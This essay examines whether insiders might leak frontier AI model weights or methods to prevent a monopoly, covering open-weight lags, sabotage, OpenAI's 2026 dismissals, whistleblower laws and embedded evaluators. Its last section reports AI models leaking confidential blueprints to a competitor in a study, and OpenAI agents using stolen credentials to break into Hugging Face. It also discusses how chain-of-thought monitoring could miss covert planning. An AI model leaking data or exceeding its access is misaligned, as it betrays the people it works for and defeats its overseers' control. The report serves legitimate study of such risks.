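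The lag in hacking ability seems to be slightly longer. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On short tasks, the better one, GLM-5.2, did as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In long simulated attacks, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Barry's later analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

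More recent estimates differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177, based on how long ago closed models had reached the same scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made it harder to copy their models by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). The nine months is a forecast, so it does not directly contradict Raschka's measurements.

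Together, these estimates suggest that an ordinary leak would save a rival between three and nine months. That is less than most estimates of the time the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union, and it limits the benefit of a leak. Suppose that an AI monopoly carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, and that a second holder eliminated that risk. A leak that saved six months would then reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, or by less if having two holders was also dangerous.

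The figures may misstate how much time a leak would save a rival state. The state might have a secret model that is better than anything its companies publish, in which case a leak would save it even less time. Or the developer might have an unreleased model that is far ahead of its public ones, and leaking that model would save more. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. If they don't, the lag will grow, and so will the time a leak could save.

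### What the weights leave out

The recipient of leaked weights needs chips to run them, though it does not have to build anything like the Soviet plutonium industry. One copy takes up a small part of a data centre, but doing the work of a million people would take a great many copies. With a quarter of the developer's computing power, the recipient could run about a quarter as many. Its AI would be as good as the developer's, but it could run fewer copies, so the leak would end the monopoly without creating parity. The recipient would also have to decide how many chips to divert from training its own models.

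The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee says that they show the architecture "but not much else", unless the model learned some of the developer's secrets during training. RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) allow for slightly more in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, noting that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

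Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus mainly on the methods themselves, which they call algorithmic insights. They report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress in methods has the same effect as nearly tripling computing power, and a rival whose methods are six months out of date needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as the front-runner to train an equally good model.

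Leaked methods would remove that disadvantage, and the rival could keep using them in later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think such a leak could save an adversary years. Leaking methods would also be closer to what Hall did, because an important AI method may be simple enough to explain in conversation. But the rival would still need chips. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A leaked method would help such a company use its chips better, unlike a leaked model, which it would also have to run on them.

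### A rival six months behind

Suppose that a developer and its rival both improve at the same steady pace, with the rival six months behind. An insider gives the rival the developer's best model. If the rival can run it but learns nothing from it, the gap between the best models that each can use changes like this:

| Months after the leak | Gap without the leak | Gap with the leak |
|---|---|---|
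| 0 | 6 months | None |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 6 months |

The rival catches up on the day of the leak, then falls another month behind each month because the developer keeps improving its models while the leaked one stays the same. After six months, the rival's own engineers have built a model as good as the leaked one, so the leak no longer makes any difference. To stay level, the rival would have to train the leaked model's successor itself or find another leaker.

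After this kind of leak, the developer could still pause for six months to work on safety without being overtaken, since the rival would need that long to train anything better than the leaked model. The rival could probably shorten that time somewhat by training the leaked model further. The developer might also panic and speed up. The more certain harm is that another government could use a dangerous model for those six months without the developer's restrictions.

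### A model that speeds up AI research

Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be one that the developer uses internally and has not released. He imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast, which would help a lagging country leap ahead.

To see why, measure progress in months of work at the old pace. Without a leak, only the developer speeds up. With one, both do, provided the rival has enough computers to run as many copies. Six months later, the gap would be:

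| How much the model speeds up research | Gap without the leak | Gap with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 months of work | 6 months of work |
| 2 times | 12 months of work | 6 months of work |
| 5 times | 30 months of work | 6 months of work |

So the leak would stop the developer's lead from growing, but it would not close the gap permanently. The effect would probably be weaker than the table suggests, because the developer's next model would be even better at research, and the rival would not have it. A rival with fewer chips would also get a smaller speed-up to begin with.

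The fivefold figure is invented, but AI models already do some of this work. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80 per cent of its code with its own model, and that OpenAI used one to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. These figures don't measure how much faster research as a whole has become, because writing code is only part of it.

Hall's argument would be strongest here. A developer whose lead grows every month might gain a permanent monopoly, so the benefit of a leak would last longer than a few months. But the leak would also do the most harm to safety. If both sides had a model that doubled the speed of research, the rival could make up six months of work in three, so the developer could pause for at most three months without being overtaken. At five times the speed, it could pause for about five weeks. An insider who feared both a monopoly and an uncontrolled AI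 would reduce the first danger but increase the second, at a time when both were greatest.

### The NSA's leaked tools

A public leak would have all these effects on the rival state and would also arm everyone else who could run the model. The closest precedent is a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking people's files and demanding payment. WannaCry badly disrupted hospitals in England. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same tool to attack Ukraine and then crippled companies elsewhere, including the shipping firm Maersk. The American and British governments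 blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

Nobody has publicly established who leaked the tools. The source may have been an insider or a foreign intelligence service, so this cannot count as a leak intended to preserve a balance of power. But it shows what can happen when a state loses exclusive control of such a capability. The tools reached a poor, isolated dictatorship as well as a great power, and most of the victims had no part in any rivalry with the NSA.

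Microsoft had repaired the flaw in March, a month before EternalBlue became public, but many people had not installed the update. An AI model is harder to guard against because it can look for new flaws, and no single repair would make it harmless. It is also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks on a company's network cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, at the developer's advertised price, and $85 with the closed models it compared. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.)

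AISI sees the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models as a period in which defenders with access to the closed models can prepare. A public leak would end that period at once. A secret transfer would not give criminals access any sooner unless the recipient passed the model on, as Khan did with Pakistan's centrifuges. The secret transfer therefore seems less dangerous for most people outside the two rival states.

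### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that started an argument about how widely AI should spread. It was nearly as good as the best American models and much cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models, the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, and technology companies began to worry about a ban on open weights.

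Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July, had been signed by more than 270 organisations by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argued that keeping advanced AI in a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves a critical technology with a few providers. They said that defenders against hackers need models comparable to the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that its developer might miss. They conceded that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

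Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, he said the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for "permanent military superiority" or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on open weights, because the worst model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security service. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. To address both, he wanted to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and make every sufficiently capable model pass safety tests, whether open or closed.

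The two sides disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories cite software, where a defender can use a model to find and fix flaws. Amodei cites biology, where he fears a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both may be right about their own example. If so, the effect of a public leak would depend on what the model was good at, which an insider would need to know before leaking it.

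Each side also has a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors. Amodei denied it. The accusation does not fit his proposals very well, since mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but fewer chips and less distillation in China would help the company.

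Neither text defends leaks. The signatories want developers to be free to publish their own models, but they say concern about unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models is legitimate. An insider could still borrow the letter's objection to a few companies holding the technology and Amodei's fear of a permanent military advantage. Amodei assumes that this advantage is dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government and that an American lead is the remedy. Hall trusted Moscow more than Washington, and someone who trusted neither would ask why the United States should be the exception. Antirez puts this question to Amodei directly and says it is not clear that China could impose its dominance more easily than the United States could.

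Antirez also explains why a leak is more dangerous than a release. Developers test open models before publishing them, and similar models have usually been available for some time by then. A leak could put an untested model into circulation before anyone had prepared for it, and he points out that one person with access could cause it. His point about timing is convincing, but he relies too much on testing. AISI found that the safeguards on the two open-weight models barely hindered its hacking tests.

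### Sabotage instead of a leak

Rival states might act to prevent a monopoly before any insider leaks the model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to sabotage any country's attempt to gain sole control of AI far more capable than people. A rival could begin with covert cyberattacks on the project and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every great power could do this to the others, none could expect a bid for monopoly to succeed. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

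If Hendrycks and his colleagues are right that sabotage can prevent a monopoly, a leak is much less necessary. Sabotage holds back the front-runner so that nobody gets the dangerous system, while a leak gives it to two or more powers. Hendrycks's group also wants states to keep model weights away from terrorists, which a public leak would make impossible.

Sabotage works only if the rival notices the project in time, knows where it is, and can set it back for long enough. Iran is a discouraging example, because inspectors still could not say where its enriched uranium was after two rounds of bombing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China have them, so a threat to bomb their data centres may not be believable.

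A leak could weaken this kind of deterrence further. A government that has secretly received the front-runner's model has less reason to risk sabotage, and the front-runner may not know about that government's copy and cannot easily destroy it.

An insider who accepted this theory would do better to leak a warning than the model's weights. Rivals can threaten a project only if they know about it, so a warning that a developer was close to a decisive system might be enough to stop a monopoly without giving anyone else the system. But the warning could also provoke an attack based on one person's estimate of how close the system was, which might be wrong.

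## What AI developers can do about insiders who object to a monopoly

An AI developer can make it harder for any one employee to take a model, and it can give employees who fear a monopoly a lawful way to act on that fear. These efforts conflict because barring staff from discussing their work with outsiders reduces what they can leak but also limits whom they can warn.

### An insider whom money does not tempt

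High pay gives an employee something to lose, so it should deter someone who would leak for money. It would probably not have deterred Theodore Hall, who risked execution and apparently took no payment.

In 2024 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo only wanted to be free to speak, and speaking is a much smaller step than giving away a model. Still, his choice suggests that pay would not restrain every insider.

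A developer that talks about dominance might give its staff a motive to leak. At Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat was dismayed by his superiors' attitude to the Russians, and David Greenglass said this attitude made left-wing staff resentful. An AI engineer who keeps hearing that one company or country must win might start to wonder what it will do after it wins.

The evidence for this is weak. Greenglass was a communist before he heard what his managers said, Rotblat resigned instead of leaking, and Hall said his fear came from expecting another depression. Nobody has shown that an AI insider leaked a model to prevent a monopoly. A survey asking AI employees how they would react if their employer got far ahead of its competitors would be better evidence than these cases.

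Background checks are also poorly suited to catching this kind of insider. They typically look for debts, crimes and ties to foreign governments, and Hall had no contact with Soviet intelligence when he joined. A political check might have caught him, because he had belonged to the Young Communist League. But an AI developer that turned away everyone who worries about concentrated power would lose the people most likely to object if its own executives tried to seize power.

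### Limits on access

RAND recommended in 2024 that developers let fewer people reach a model's weights, vet those who can, and require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Limited access and shared approval work without guessing employees' motives. Shared approval also weakens the unilateralist's curse, because one overconfident person can no longer act alone. If two people judge independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a leak, the chance that both approve it is 0.01 per cent. The real protection is smaller, because colleagues with the same politics do not judge independently.

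These measures protect weights better than training methods, because an engineer may be able to remember the methods. Protecting methods as strictly as weights would require a developer to keep them from many of its own researchers, which would probably harm its research.

For a more recent research agenda, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which work on AI security was most important. They put first a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Two of their top ten priorities would use special hardware to protect weights. The agenda also calls for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI, but this is not in the top ten. The experts seem to worry more about foreign states and AI agents than about principled employees, although hardware that keeps weights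 from a foreign spy should also keep them from an employee. (Several of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.)

Developers' formal commitments about insiders are fairly general. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe the main ones:

- Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or carry out sabotage.
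- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, and to follow it. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan.
- OpenAI's own safety framework calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators more, including how many people have each level of access, how they vet those people, and what security violations they have recorded. They recommend doing this confidentially, because describing the defences publicly could help a malicious insider.

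### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Korbak and Balesni had been trying to keep AI models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the written working a model produces before it answers, which people can read to check what the model is planning. Over the summer, some employees of AI companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt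 about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the outside evaluator METR investigate and put Korbak on the team that worked with it. METR brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

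On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. The company fired all three a week later.

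OpenAI says the three people who wrote the open letter violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express quotes in full, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in the letter, but it did not explain what the breach was. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter, they also deny being the source of The Information's article, according to Khushi's Reuters report. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, says he was not the source either. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, 2026).

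The researchers say OpenAI gave each a different reason, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. It told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR. It told Balesni he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets. It told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong.

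Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing secrets or breaching someone's privacy. But the researchers say it gave them no written explanation, and the company has not said publicly which information it believes they mishandled.

OpenAI suspected a leak of information about the design of its models, and nobody has accused the three researchers of taking model weights. Even if OpenAI was right, nothing suggests that they wanted to help a rival or end a monopoly. Their dismissal still matters to an insider who has either aim, because it affects what employees expect to happen if they talk to outsiders.

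On 11 September Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. He lost his job three weeks later. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against critics would also deny it, so OpenAI's denial can do little to reassure the remaining staff. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is not neutral, but the fear would be reasonable. Most frightened employees would probably keep quiet, but one who felt strongly enough might decide that leaking anonymously was safer than speaking openly.

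OpenAI has a real problem because someone can give away a design secret in one conversation, and disappearing messages leave investigators nothing to check. Korbak says using disappearing messages is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If every researcher decided alone what was safe to share, the most careless one would determine what got out. The company could instead write down whom staff may talk to, through which channels and about what. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff can work with auditors.

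Anthropic has partly done this. In October it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, and said its employees should share information with them, except in categories it considered likely to leak, such as model architectures. Employees at least know what they may share. But the exception covers what had worried the researchers at OpenAI, since a new architecture could make a model's reasoning unreadable.

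In April 2024, OpenAI had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what information the case concerned. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

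*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October about the 2026 dismissals. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted a promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The Democrats wanted answers by 13 November. Their party won both houses of Congress that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so from January its committees will be able to demand answers by subpoena.

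### Whistleblower laws

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An insider who fears a monopoly has the same problem, because no law forbids a company from being far ahead in AI.

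A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help somewhat. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

- security weaknesses that could let others, such as foreign entities, steal AI technology
- violations of federal law
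- a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

The bill would clearly protect an employee who warned that a model was easy to leak. It might also protect one who reported a planned abuse of a monopoly, if that counted as a specific danger, but a general fear of monopoly would probably be too vague. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly in the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

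Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included whistleblower protections in a draft AI regulation bill in June 2026, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the pair's FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

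Even if they were better drafted, these laws would still encourage insiders to report to American authorities, which is little use to someone who fears that the American government will be the monopolist.

### Embedded evaluators

External evaluators embedded in a company could assure a worried employee that someone else would notice an abuse. In September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

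In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had asked for a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three fired researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

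Apollo has better terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee's warning could therefore reach the public, but OpenAI would have considerable control over how much of it was published.

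The four organisations are checking whether OpenAI's models obey the company and whether its safeguards work. None of them will examine how far ahead OpenAI is or who could use its models to gain power. An insider who expects the models to obey perfectly, and fears what the company or government will do with them, would learn little from a good result.

### The employee letter

Employees can also object together in public. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development, has kept gaining signatures. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Wang as saying that she had signed it with 1,385 others. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier AI companies.

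The letter reveals no secrets and leaves the decision to governments, so it avoids the main objections to Hall's act. Its signatories are also much freer than the Manhattan Project scientists were. The authorities kept those scientists' petition against using the bomb secret. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September, but an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had already resigned with a public warning, so the letter may deserve only some of the credit.

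The signatories were mainly worried about speed, but an international slowdown could also make a monopoly less likely by stopping a front-runner from using AI to keep pulling further ahead. If only the United States slowed down, the result would depend on whether China used the time to catch up or to take the lead.

### Promises to share power

A developer could address the fear of monopoly by promising to share the benefits of its AI or limit its own power. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the charter leaves OpenAI to judge what counts as undue, and an employee who distrusts the company has no reason to rely on its judgement.

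The McMahon Act, which ended Britain's access to American atomic research, shows why such a promise needs to bind later leaders too. Altman's pledge about evaluators had shrunk within about two months. A promise would be more credible if someone outside the company could enforce it. A contract could give other governments access to the AI once it passed an agreed level, or a law could require several independent bodies to approve its use by the army or police. Either arrangement would be hard to negotiate, and the contract would itself spread the technology, although openly and on agreed terms.

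### Would any of this have satisfied Hall?

Whistleblower protection would not have satisfied Hall, because he would have had to complain to the government whose future he feared. American evaluators would not have helped either, for the same reason. He might well have signed a public letter, but wartime secrecy ruled one out.

A binding agreement to tell Moscow about the bomb and put it under international control would have come closest, because it could have eased Hall's fear of blackmail. Alan Nunn May claimed that the prospect of international control helped him stop, which is some, though not strong, evidence that such an agreement can influence a leaker.

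If Hall trusted only the Soviet Union with the bomb, as he told Kurnakov, he might have leaked no matter what Washington promised. If he was instead worried about an American monopoly, as he said in the 1990s, he would have been much easier to satisfy. A developer should expect lawful channels for objections to work with insiders whose real concern is balance and to fail with those loyal to the leak's recipient, so it also needs to limit access.

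### AI systems as leakers

An AI system can have an insider's access, although the definition of an insider covers only people. According to Delaney and colleagues, the models companies use internally often have access to training systems, security controls and model weights. Companies may also use a model for some time before outsiders hear of it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement in April 2026.

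In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether sixteen models from several developers would abuse their access to confidential information. The models handled email for invented companies. In one version, the researchers gave a model the goal of serving American interests, and the company then adopted a strategy that conflicted with that goal. Someone at another firm, who claimed to share the model's goal, asked it for confidential blueprints. Models from all the developers leaked information to a competitor in at least some runs.

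A model that does this resembles Klaus Fuchs more than Hall, because it helps a recipient who shares its goal and the experiment did not involve a monopoly. The researchers chose the goal and set up the conflict, so the results show that a model can leak for something like a principle, but not how often one would in ordinary work. A closer test would be to tell a model to prevent any one power from dominating, then let it discover that its developer was about to dominate.

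In 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press. The incident shows that AI systems can go far beyond what their developer has authorised, even outside an invented company. However, the agents were seeking information for a task they had been set, not giving anything to a rival.

Delaney and colleagues recommend assessing people and AI systems in parallel, by the means, motive and opportunity of each. Motive may be easier to study in an AI, because a company can put a model in many fake situations where it seems able to misbehave unobserved, and can look for signs of its aims in its internal workings. Employees would not accept such treatment. On the other hand, a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and they could all make the same mistake, so requiring two copies to approve an action would add much less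 protection than requiring two people.

Apollo's work at OpenAI deals with part of this problem. Apollo will assess whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against the company, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Detection depends partly on whether people can still read models' chains of thought, which OpenAI's researchers relied on when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. If future models write down less of their reasoning, as Korbak and Balesni feared, the company will find it harder to notice that one of them is planning a leak.
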